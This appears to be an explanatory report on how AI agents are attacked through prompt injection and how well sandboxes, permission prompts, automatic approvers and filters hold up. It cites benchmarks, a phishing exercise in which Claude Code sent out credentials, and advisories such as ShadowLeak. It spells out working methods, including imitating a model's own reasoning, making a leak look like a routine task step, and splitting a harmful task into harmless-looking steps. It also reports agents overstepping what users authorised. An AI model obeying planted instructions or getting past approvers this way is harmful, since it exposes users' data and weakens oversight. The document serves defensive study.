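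On OpenClaw, four of the five models followed the planted instructions more than half the time, which supports the high rating. But newer models have replaced all five, and the leak rates can overstate theft because they count a password in the agent's own log even if no outsider sees it. The 8% for Opus 4.6, however, understates the risk. On a second measure, which weights each password by the damage its loss would do, about a third of the planted secrets still ended up somewhere they should not have been.

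NemoClaw did only slightly better than OpenClaw. Across all 406 tasks and five models, attacks succeeded an average of 51.7% of the time on NemoClaw and 53.5% on OpenClaw, and Niu and colleagues conclude that coarse sandboxing contributes little. They credit NemoClaw only with running the gateway and the tools under separate user accounts. Their Google tasks could not test NemoClaw's network rules, because the simulated services never open an outside connection that the rules could block. The booking service has a similar gap, because its email is sent through a tool that the container's rules do not cover.

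SeClaw's defences helped some models but not others. With GPT-5.4, leaks fell from 68% to 14%, but with Gemini 3.1 Pro the success rate of injections rose from 58% to 71%. The researchers say this is because SeClaw has the model send notifications by filling in a form. Some models that had left passwords out of free text then put them in the required field.

*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested the email route more directly, using a real OpenClaw installation on a virtual machine and a live Gmail test account. Each of five models received 50 planted emails, some of which tried to make it forward a summary of the inbox to a stranger. The emails succeeded 20% of the time with GPT-5.3-Codex, between 6% and 12% with three other models, and 2% with Claude Opus 4.6. Messages in group chats succeeded in all 15 cases with every model, partly because OpenClaw labelled them as coming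 from the user.

A customer can write more than once, which raises the chance of a successful attack above the 2% rate for a single email. If every email had an independent 2% chance, 35 of them would give the attacker roughly even odds of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, because a model that rejects one version may reject similar ones. The odds could therefore be a good deal lower. Even so, a business that keeps thousands of records behind a mailbox anyone can email has some reason to plan for the injection succeeding.

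Zhao and colleagues then added two defences. One filtered incoming text, and the other checked every tool call before it ran and could allow it, block it, or hold it for a person to approve. No attack succeeded against GPT-5.3-Codex, the only model they tested with these defences. They had written seven of the defences' rules to suit the resources in their own test, so the result may not carry over to other attacks. In a separate set of ordinary tasks, the tool-call check interrupted 9 of 899 calls, blocking one and sending the other eight to a person.

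## A phishing test at Anthropic: why permission prompts give weak protection

Zhao and colleagues' tool-call check sent eight doubtful calls to a person, on the assumption that a person would judge them well. Many desktop agents rely on the same assumption when they ask the user to approve a risky action. In February 2026 Anthropic ran an internal exercise in which the attacker misled the user, who then gave the attacker's instructions to the agent.

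### The exercise

Anthropic reports that one of its researchers sent an employee a phishing email that looked like a colleague's request for help and included a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt read like routine instructions, but one setup step told Claude to read the employee's cloud credentials (the keys to a company's rented servers) and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. In 25 repeat runs, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

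This was direct prompt injection. Anthropic's defences in the model compare what the agent does with what the user wants. This can expose an indirect injection, such as a document that tells the agent to send the user's keys to a stranger when the user only asked for a summary. Here the user's message asked for the transfer, so the action matched the request.

Anthropic says a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. That is a little generous, because a careful contractor might have asked why a setup step needed to send keys outside the company, which was odd no matter who requested it.

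After the exercise, the team shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. A prompt written to fool a person could now reach those agents as an indirect injection, so the team added a marker to the thread that would show if any agent picked it up.

### Which boundaries would have stopped it

Anthropic says that an egress rule could have blocked the transfer regardless of who asked for it, and that a file boundary could have kept the agent from accessing the credentials.

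Claude Code's operating-system sandbox provides these only in part. It restricts writing but not reading, so the agent could still open a credentials file unless someone had blocked access to it. The sandbox's network block would have stopped the transfer at first, but an employee who trusted the email enough to paste in the prompt might have approved the new address when prompted. Stopping this attack requires a network boundary that the user can't open, such as a list of allowed addresses that an administrator controls. Even then, an attacker with an account on an approved service could get around it, as in the Claude Cowork case.

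Anthropic does not report whether the sandbox was on during the exercise or whether Claude Code asked the employee to approve anything. The 24 out of 25 result therefore measures how readily the model complied, and the evidence about permission prompts comes from other sources.

### From prompts to an automatic approver

When Claude Code launched, it could read files freely but had to ask before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Within weeks Anthropic saw approval fatigue, in which people who face many prompts stop paying attention to them. It added the sandbox so that the agent could work inside a boundary without asking each time, and later added auto mode, in which a second model decides whether to approve actions.

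Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how the approver works. File reads and edits inside the project folder go ahead unchecked. For most other actions, including commands and web requests, the approver checks the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations or the content that tools return, such as a stranger's document, so neither can directly influence its decision. A quick first pass flags doubtful actions, and a slower second pass reasons about them. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision goes back to the user.

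| Anthropic's figure | What it counted | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Users approved about 93% of prompts | answers from Claude Code users | how many of the approved commands were harmful |
| The sandbox cut prompts by 84% | use inside Anthropic | whether people read the remaining prompts |
| The approver caught about 83% of overeager actions and missed about 17% | 52 real actions | how it handles attackers |
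| The approver missed 5.7% of attempts to send data out | 1,000 invented attempts | attackers who adapt to it |
| The approver blocked 0.4% of harmless actions | 10,000 real tool calls by employees | other kinds of work |

An overeager action is one where the agent understands the user's goal but goes further than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. An injected agent may run the same command on an attacker's behalf, but the 83% does not measure how often the approver would catch an attacker who had planned how to get past it. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, and it is consistent with a true miss rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

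In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the approver recognised the danger but took something the user had said as permission, without checking whether it covered that particular action. A phished user goes further and gives explicit permission.

By August 2026, Anthropic had added a rule that the approver should never approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets outside. Users who want such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. The rule concerns the content of the action, which is what was odd in the phishing exercise. It is less clear how reliably the approver follows the rule. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested the approver on office, travel and banking tasks, and it allowed every call tested when the instruction for the call was in the user's message. Those tasks did not involve cloud credentials, so the result doesn't show that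 the new rule fails, but it does show how much the user's words influence the approver's decisions.

### Fatigue

Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a 93% approval rate does not prove carelessness. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a more direct test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what looked like an ordinary coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, whereas the automatic approver blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

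The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users. Anthropic also published the result to justify making the approver the default. But research on a related task is consistent with the result. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on individual lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

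Some users turn off the prompts. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that automatic approval had contributed to the harm in 80 of 290 reports of agents harming users' files. These users knew the risk but didn't want to answer hundreds of prompts in a session.

### Commands that users cannot judge

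Users may read every prompt and still not understand what it asks. Anthropic put Cowork in a virtual machine for this reason, but programmers face the problem too, because a command may not show what it will do. In 31 of the 290 reports, the prompt had shown a command but not its effect on the user's files. Approving a routine-looking request to run a project's setup script authorises whatever code the script contains. Lasso's attack on NemoClaw used that kind of routine installation.

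*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, finds that most prompts in current products show only the command on a single line, the least informative format. Products preview file edits and summarize whole plans, but don't do the same for individual commands.

For data leaks, a permission prompt also needs to show who will receive the data. In the January attack on Claude Cowork, a prompt could have correctly shown Anthropic's API as the destination, and most users would have approved it. To recognize the leak, they would have needed to know that the API key belonged to someone else's account.

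### Permission for a tool and not for a purpose

Many permission systems let a user approve a tool permanently. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a small study in which 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three said they read prompts carefully. In the standard design that the paper compares with its own, choosing "Always Allow" approved every later use of the tool.

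Sharma and colleagues use a banking task to show what this can permit. A user asks an agent to read a landlord's notice and adjust the monthly rent payment. The agent has to use the tool for updating standing payments to raise the rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. An instruction planted in the same notice tells the agent to redirect a different standing payment to the attacker. Redirecting that payment takes the same tool with different details, so a system that approves tools by name has to allow both updates or neither.

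Sharma and colleagues offered each defence thousands of tool calls that a task did not need, weighted by the harm they could do. A list of approved tool names, written separately for each task, allowed 36% of the weighted total and would have let through 99 of 609 planted attacks. Claude Code's approver, a model that reads every request, allowed 30% and would have let through 74 of 581. The approver did not do much better than the list here, though the two results are not strictly comparable, because the approver was built for programming and the test covered only the calls that its agent was willing to make.

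One reason may be that users rarely spell out the purpose. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the automatic approvers in three programming agents on jobs such as deleting old files. When an agent tried to go beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, Claude Code's approver allowed 13 of 24 actions, Codex's 78 of 84, and Qwen Code's 28 of 35. These rates are far higher than Anthropic's 17%, but the requests were deliberately vague. In 132 of the 143 cases, the action broke a rule that was in neither the request nor the tools' output, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files.

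When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, the approvers wrongly allowed between 8% and 26% of these actions, compared with between 67% and 92% before. They also blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the rules stated, none tried to go beyond its limits. Stating the rules is an easy way to restrain overeager agents, but it would not have helped the phished employee, whose request spelled out the attacker's purpose.

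Vendors can also leave gaps when they decide which actions need approval, as Microsoft did by exempting Copilot Cowork's messages to the user.

### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

Opening a folder in Claude Code brings up a prompt to confirm that the user trusts it. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of flaws that took effect before the user had answered. In the simplest case, a programmer downloads a stranger's project to review it, and the project includes a settings file with a command for Claude Code to run at startup. Claude Code read the file before it showed the prompt, so the command ran regardless of the programmer's answer.

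Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) described flaws of this kind for the security vendor Check Point in *Caught in the Hook*. One flaw could leak a credential without running any command. According to ThaiCERT's *Critical Vulnerabilities in Claude Code Could Enable Remote Code Execution*, a project's settings could direct Claude Code's requests to an attacker's server, and the program could send the user's API key there before showing the trust warning. Check Point warns that a stolen key could expose a team's files in a shared workspace.

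Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it reads or runs a project's settings. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes a related safeguard that stops a project's own settings from switching on auto mode or turning off permission prompts. Unlike fatigue, the flaws were ordinary software faults that a vendor could patch. The startup command ran without the model, so an attacker did not have to mislead it. The protection now depends on the user's decision about a folder whose contents they may not have read.

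### When prompts do help

A good permission prompt can let the user stop a particular file from going to a particular recipient, even when the file and the address are each on an allowed list. In the expense example, if the agent had to ask "Send the payroll file to the exchange-rate website?", the user would know the answer immediately. The prompt works because it names the file and the recipient, and the user can judge the purpose.

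People look harder at some requests than others. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject only 3% of individual permission prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some of those rejections surely reflect taste rather than safety concerns, but they show that users will read and reject larger, less frequent requests. In Anthropic's data, experienced users also approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but interrupt the agent more often. They watch for the agent going wrong instead of checking every step. This works only if the user recognises the problem in time, and a single upload of credentials may finish before anyone can react.

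Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, found that people without a software background could catch many errors when the prompts were clear. The study had 113 people supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt explained the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who decided on each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven overreaching actions. 12 of 34 let the agent read private messages, while 30 let it phone the airport.

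Another group in Yan's study wrote general rules in advance, such as that the agent should "never" spend money or should "ask" first. They blocked only about 40%, mainly because they chose "ask" for most rules and then approved what the agent proposed. So being asked less often did not make these participants more careful. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a compatible result from a simulation, in which fewer prompts helped only if the remaining ones covered the actions that mattered. How quickly people tire was an assumption in the simulation, so the result doesn't show how many prompts are too many.

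The 60% in Yan's study and the 13.6% among Anthropic's testers are not directly comparable. Yan's participants saw few prompts, many of them for unwanted actions, and no attacker wrote the requests. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command among routine ones. The difference still fits the view that prompts work best when they are rare and describe consequences. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even though it has made the automatic approver the default.

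### Harmless requests that lead to harm

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, April 2026) tested computer-use agents on 300 tasks in which the simulated users, like the phished employee, mean no harm. Every task begins with a request that looks harmless. The danger comes from something the agent encounters, such as a fake bank website, or from the effects of completing the task. The agents worked in a virtual machine with invented personal data and simulated email accounts.

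Twenty-five of the tasks concern data exfiltration. In one, the user asks the agent to open a link in an email and paste a confidential client list into the linked website. In another, a supposed support ticket leads to a diagnostic page, and the user asks the agent to paste in the private key to a company server. Others involve running a program that uploads credentials. The agent could have found this out by reading the code first.

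The researchers ran each task three times and counted an attack as successful if the agent caused the harm at least once.

| Agent | Data exfiltration (25 tasks) | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92% | 73% |
| Six open models | 96–100% | 94–99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with GPT-5 planning the steps | 100% | 93% |

These rates count the worst of three runs, so they are higher than a user would see in a single attempt. Opus 4.5 caused harm in all three runs on 89 of the 300 tasks, or about 30%. Anthropic has since released newer models, so these rates do not describe its current ones.

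The last row shows a weakness that also affects step-by-step approval. When a planning model divides a task into steps, each step can look harmless by itself. Ding and colleagues took 43 tasks that Sonnet 4.5 had refused when working alone and gave the model the planner's list of steps instead of the user's request. The attack success rate rose from 28% to 79%. A person who approves "open the file", "copy the text" and "paste it here" one at a time faces much the same difficulty.

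A prompt just before the data left would have helped only if it gave the user new information. In many of the exfiltration tasks, the user had already asked for the transfer and would probably have approved a prompt that repeated the request. The user needed to know that the website did not belong to the company it appeared to represent.

The Claude models refused some tasks, but nearly always at the first step. They rarely stopped if the danger appeared later. The researchers also took 50 tasks on which Opus 4.5 had failed every time and added an instruction to check for harm and refuse it. Opus 4.5 still caused harm on half of the tasks, and Sonnet 4.5 on 84%.

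## Experiments on how often models obey planted instructions

A sandbox that permits unwanted data flows would do little harm if the model never obeyed planted instructions. Models resist these instructions much better than they used to, and attack success rates have fallen a long way on some tests. But attackers can still raise those rates by rewording an attack or trying again, so the next model may not make the sandbox's gap harmless.

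### From crude commands to social engineering

According to OpenAI's March 2026 post, early injections could be as simple as adding instructions for visiting AI agents to a Wikipedia article, and models often obeyed them. Newer models are less vulnerable to such instructions. OpenAI finds that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the kind of deception that con artists use on people.

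In 2025, outside researchers reported an attack on ChatGPT that used a planted email. The email looked like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting and listed some routine tasks, one of which would send an employee's personal details to an outsider. The attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails.

Plausible requests are hard for filters that classify incoming text as malicious or harmless before the model reads it. An order to an AI agent looks out of place in an encyclopedia article, but a request to pass an employee's details to a compliance service might be genuine. To classify that request correctly, a filter would need information about whether the company uses that service and whether the sender works there. OpenAI compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context, and reports that such filters usually miss fully developed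 attacks.

OpenAI suggests treating the agent like a customer service worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some customers to lie, so it caps refunds instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. OpenAI expects that a maximally intelligent model could resist social engineering better than a person, but says that using one will not always be feasible or worth the cost.

### Why models mistake who is speaking

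*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested whether models use the role labels in a prompt to work out who wrote each piece of text, and found that models rely more on how the text sounds.

The researchers built probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to estimate which role the model assigns to each word. They trained the probes on ordinary web text, with the same passages placed under five labels: system, user, tool output, the model's reasoning and the model's answer. Only the labels differed, so the probes could not learn to recognise a role by its typical style.

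They then ran the probes on 200 real conversations in each of four open-weight models. When they relabelled the users' messages as tool output, the probes still gave a probability of 76% to 88% that the text came from a user, and never more than 20% that it was tool output. The style of the text therefore outweighed its label, which matters because a stranger who writes an email can choose its style even though the agent's program controls the label.

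To connect this to data theft, Ye and colleagues made 1,000 attempts to get an agent to upload a private file while it summarised a web page. They kept the planted command the same and varied the text around it using 212 templates. They grouped the attempts by how strongly the probe classified the command as the user's own words. The attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest group and 70% in the highest. The probe's reading came before the model had written anything, so it predicted the outcome.

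In another of their experiments, the planted text imitated the model's own reasoning instead of the user. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they are meant to trust it. An ordinary planted command got the agent to upload the file in at most 2% of attempts on five of six OpenAI models, and in 26% on the sixth. Adding imitated reasoning raised the rate to between 56% and 70% on all six.

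The imitation worked even without a good argument. In a related test on harmful chat requests, absurd justifications succeeded 60% of the time and plausible ones 63%. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Ye and colleagues distinguish two ways a model can resist an injection. It can identify that the text came from a web page and so has no authority, or it can detect that the text matches an attack pattern from its training. They conclude that current models mostly do the second, which explains why a model can resist almost every familiar attack and then obey a new one. Training on more patterns also causes false alarms, because a model that learns to treat every request to upload a file as suspicious will do the same with some of the user's own requests.

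The researchers used the probes only on open-weight models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, because the probes need access to a model's internals. Larger models may keep the roles apart better. In the 1,000 attempts, a template that made the command sound more like the user might also have made it more persuasive in some other way. This is less likely because the probe's reading still predicted success among templates that claimed the same role. The researchers suggest that a mismatch between the label and the probe's reading could serve as a warning before the agent acts, but they leave this for future work.

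### The same leak in different words

*The Framing Gap* examined the attacker's wording. The researchers gave an agent a fake secret, told it to send the secret only to one trusted server, and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained instructions meant to get the secret sent elsewhere. The agent's tools only recorded what it tried to do, so no data left the machine. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent had kept the secret when it read a page without planted instructions.

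The researchers started with ten kinds of openly worded attack, and GPT-4o resisted them in all 200 trials. They then rewrote one kind so that sending the secret looked like a normal step in the task. Across eight versions, including the original, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 40% of trials, and two of the versions worked every time. Four of the other five models also leaked far more often after the rewording. The fifth, a small Mistral model, leaked about a quarter of the time either way.

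One of the ten original kinds of planted instruction used familiar social engineering, such as urgency. It failed every time on the three models whose results are broken down by kind. The versions that worked applied no pressure and made the leak look routine. OpenAI's example email did the same, so "social engineering" here resembles a convincing work request more than a threat or a plea.

When the researchers deleted the rule that told GPT-4o to protect the secret, it still ignored the openly worded attacks, and its leak rate for the reworded ones rose only from 32% to 38%. That difference is within the variation they saw between identical runs. Whether GPT-4o leaked the secret seemed to depend on certain vocabulary in the web page and hardly at all on the rule, which fits the view of Ye and colleagues that models recognise patterns.

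Small changes in wording had large effects. Five paraphrases of one successful attack worked between 0% and 100% of the time, with an average of 52%. An attacker who tried three of the five would have had about a 96% chance that at least one worked. The researchers also wrote 13 entirely new attacks, none of which worked in 130 trials. Adapting a successful attack is therefore easy, even though finding one by hand is hard.

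The study then tried several defences against the reworded attacks.

| Defence | Model | Leaks without it | Leaks with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rule against passing on the secret in any form | GPT-4o | 32% | 0% |
| A rule that lists forbidden methods, without "in any form" | GPT-4o | 32% | 49% |
| SecAlign, special training against injection | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 33% |
| A separate input channel for untrusted text | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 39% |
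| An allowlist with one destination | Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 0% |

The researchers tested SecAlign and the separate channel in only one run each, so the higher figures do not show that these defences made leaks more likely. But neither defence came close to stopping the leaks. SecAlign did work against the crude kind of attack it was trained to resist. The ordinary model obeyed such an attack in all 20 trials, and the SecAlign version in none. The allowlist stopped every leak by design, because the test had only one legitimate destination.

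A separate detector did much better than OpenAI's remarks about filters suggest. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini only to judge whether a page contained instructions to disclose a secret, and it flagged all 80 reworded pages and no clean ones. They call this result an upper bound because they had told the model exactly what to look for and no attacker was trying to deceive it. A filter on outgoing text stopped every disguise it had been built to recognise, but the secret still got out in a third of trials with other disguises.

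All six models are old by now, and the agent took only one step, so the percentages don't describe current products. They didn't describe ChatGPT at the time either. It leaked nothing in 48 trials with the reworded pages, although a model from the same company, reached through the API, had leaked every time on some of those pages. The researchers could not determine which part of the product made the difference. With 48 trials, ChatGPT's true leak rate could still have been as high as 7%.

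### Current models

The newest comparison of current models is *FrontierBreach*, by PromptArmor, the vendor that tested both Cowork products. It takes tasks from GDPval, an existing benchmark of professional work, and adds attacks based on ones PromptArmor has found in real products. The attacker's aims include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised changes to systems. The table shows results for some of the 22 models tested.

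| Model | Attack success rate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 points |
| Kimi K3 | 31.4% | ±6.6 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 33.3% | ±6.7 points |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 50.0% | ±7.1 points |
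| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 points |

The list does not include GPT-6.2 Astra. The margins correspond to roughly 200 results per model, which is too few to rank GPT-6 Astra against Claude Fable 5.2 but enough to separate the leading models from the rest. Newer models are not always safer. xAI cut its rate by almost two thirds between Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.7, but Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro did worse than the older Kimi K3.

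PromptArmor advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models, so it has an incentive to choose attacks that work. That choice is sensible for a company worried about skilled attackers, but the 10% figure for Fable 5.2 does not mean that one in ten planted emails would succeed.

OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol, another current model, resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). So about three indirect attacks in 100 succeeded, compared with one direct attack in 10,000.

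### How the rates came down

Earlier results come mostly from Gray Swan, a company that sells security testing for AI. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a three-week contest that Gray Swan ran with British and American government institutes and several AI companies. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and hide it from the user.

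Participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was among the most capable models at the time. Resistance correlated more strongly with which company made the model than with its general ability, although Anthropic's larger models resisted better than its smaller ones. Participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate throughout the three weeks, so they had not exhausted the models' weaknesses.

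Anthropic and Microsoft both advise users to watch their agents for suspicious behaviour. Because of the condition about hiding, a user who did this by reading the agent's replies would have seen nothing wrong in any of the 8,648 cases.

By May 2026 Anthropic was reporting much lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7. On Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, a single attempt succeeded about 0.1% of the time. Attackers who had 100 attempts and could adjust to earlier failures succeeded about 5% to 6% of the time. Anthropic called its defences strong but wrote that protection in the model "can't stand alone" because it will never be fully effective. In June Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan injection benchmark.

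### What happens after 100 attempts

If every attempt had the same 0.1% chance, and each was independent of the others, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Anthropic measured only 5% to 6%. This difference alone proves little, because "about 0.1%" could be a rounded 0.06%, and independent attempts at 0.06% each would give 5.8%. The comparison is clearer for two older models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures from a Gray Swan benchmark that used very strong attacks, and VentureBeat gives figures from Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6.

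| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.7, Gray Swan | about 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | 9.5% |

In every row, repeated attempts succeed less often than they would if they were independent, probably because the benchmark averages over tasks that differ in difficulty. Suppose a model is immune on 92 tasks out of 100 and has a 1.25% chance of obeying the planted instructions at each attempt on the other eight. The average success rate for one attempt is 8% of 1.25%, or 0.1%. After 100 attempts, the attacker has a 72% chance of success on each of the eight weak tasks and still none on the others, so the average is 5.7%. These numbers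 are invented, but they reproduce Anthropic's results quite well.

The average may also mislead the agent's owner. If the agent's daily work happens to be one of the weak tasks, a persistent attacker's chance of success is 72%, not 5.7%. The owner has no easy way to know whether it is one of those tasks.

Adaptive attackers learn from each failure, as Rehberger did with Claude in 2025, so their later attempts are more likely to succeed than if each attempt were independent. They can also practise on their own accounts first, where the victim sees none of the failures.

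NIST, the US standards institute, concluded from its early experiments that tests need to be adaptive, because new attacks can succeed against systems that resist the known ones. Scores on a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks will tend to improve steadily as vendors train against those attacks, whether or not their models become harder to mislead with new ones.

### Why a low rate matters for a busy agent

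Dziemian argues that even a 0.5% rate is serious because an agent may process thousands of outside inputs a day. But that rate applies only to inputs that contain an attack, and most emails don't. If an agent reads 5,000 messages, and ten of them contain attacks that it has a 0.1% chance each of obeying, the chance that it obeys at least one is about 1%.

Even a low success rate can be enough for an attacker, who can write to many people at once. If an attacker sends an email with planted instructions to 5,000 mailboxes, each with its own agent, a 0.1% success rate means five leaks on average. The attacker may not care which five mailboxes leak, and sending the rest of the emails costs almost nothing.

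Here too the attempts are not independent. All 5,000 agents may run the same model and read the same email, so they will tend to resist or fail together. Suppose that one planted email in 500 works half the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is still 0.1%, but if each email went to all 5,000 agents, 499 of the 500 would steal nothing and the other would steal data from about 2,500 people.

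Attacks that work on one vendor's model can also work on another's. Gray Swan tried 2,679 successful attacks from its contest on every model. Those that had succeeded against Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others between 44% and 81% of the time, but attacks that had succeeded against weaker models rarely worked on stronger ones. One template, with only minor changes, worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

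Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with planted text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. An attacker who wanted files instead could plant instructions in the same way.

### How a 0.1% rate and a perfect demonstration can both be true

PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork worked five times out of five, and Anthropic's phishing prompt worked 24 times out of 25, yet both companies' benchmark figures for leading models are far lower. A benchmark averages the results of many attacks, including many that fail, while a demonstration repeats an attack that someone has already found to work.

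If 999 of 1,000 attacks always fail and one always succeeds, a benchmark that runs them all would report a success rate of 0.1%, while a researcher who demonstrates only the successful attack would report 100%. A criminal would use only the successful attack. *The Framing Gap* found a milder version of this in a single model, where the same leak succeeded in none or all of the trials depending on the wording.

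The tests also differ in where they place the instructions. In the phishing test the instructions were in the user's message, and in the Copilot Cowork test they were in a skill, which an agent is supposed to follow. Benchmarks of indirect injection mostly put them in material such as emails and web pages, where a model has more reason to ignore them.

Even for one model, the result depends heavily on the test. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time in Gray Swan's contest, which counts weak and strong attempts equally, and 4.7% of the time in its benchmark of very strong attacks. Ding and colleagues measured a rate of 44% for data exfiltration in a test where users asked for the harmful step themselves. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted programming environment, but in a graphical one a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. After 200 attempts, the success rate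 there was 78.6% without Anthropic's safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Because the graphical test also gave Opus 4.6 extended time to reason, comparing the two settings can't show which difference made the model easier to mislead. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) addresses this problem with a method from a study of 14 models that combines adaptive attacks with isolating one variable at a time.

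After someone demonstrates an attack, a vendor can train its next model to refuse it. The attack's success rate may then fall from 100% to zero within months, and the benchmark average will fall too. But a company cannot learn from either number whether an attacker has already found another wording that works on the agent reading its mail.

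## ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode and link checks: closing the ways out

A company can limit what its agent is able to do even if it can't predict whether the agent will obey a planted email. OpenAI does this in ChatGPT by restricting sinks, the actions through which data can leave. One measure checks web addresses before ChatGPT opens them, and an optional setting called Lockdown Mode turns off most of the features that contact outside services. Ordinary software enforces both, so neither relies on the model to recognise an attack.

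### Sources and sinks as a design method

OpenAI regards prompt injection as a form of social engineering, so it expects some attacks to succeed and designs for that case. It looks for dangerous pairs of a source, such as a stranger's web page, and a sink, such as a tool that follows links, and puts a control on the sink.

The expense agent has perhaps three sources (emails, attached receipts and the exchange-rate website) and three sinks (sending email, uploading files and opening web addresses), which makes nine combinations. Closing any one source or sink would remove three of them. The agent has to read emails to collect receipts, but it never needs to open a web address that contains payroll data. A designer can often restrict a sink with less loss of function than closing a source would cause.

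OpenAI's stated aim is that sensitive information should not leave silently, so a check can either block the action or show the user what the agent would send and ask for confirmation.

### ShadowLeak: a request from the provider's servers

A check also has to run in the right place. *ShadowLeak* (2025), an advisory from the security company Radware, describes a leak from Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material from the web and connected accounts. The attacker sent an email with planted instructions to a user who had connected a Gmail account. When the user asked ChatGPT to research the inbox, the agent read the email, collected personal details from other messages, added them to a web address on the attacker's server and opened that address. The user did not have to open the email or click on anything. This appears to be the planted-email attack that OpenAI later used as its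 example of social engineering.

In EchoLeak, the victim's own app requested the image that carried the data, so an allowlist in the browser had a chance to block it. In ShadowLeak, the agent made the request from OpenAI's servers, and the user's computer only sent a question and received an answer. The firewall and security software at the user's company therefore had no suspicious connection to examine, and a stricter sandbox on the laptop would not have stopped the leak.

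Radware, which was offering a product to protect agents, overstated its case in claiming that the attack is impossible to prevent. The customer could not block the request, but OpenAI could, and the customer could have left Gmail disconnected. Radware (2025) reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI gave notice of a fix on 3 September. According to Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the company then found a way around that fix and reported it on 26 September, and OpenAI fixed the new flaw on 16 December.

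Any agent running in a provider's cloud, including Claude Cowork in its cloud sessions, has the same blind spot. The customer depends on whatever check the provider applies to requests leaving its servers.

### How the link check works

Opening a web page sends its full address to the website, and websites commonly log the addresses visitors request. If an attacker gets an agent to open an address containing a person's name or a document's title, the attacker can read that information in the site's log. An agent may request an image or a link preview in the background, so the user may never notice.

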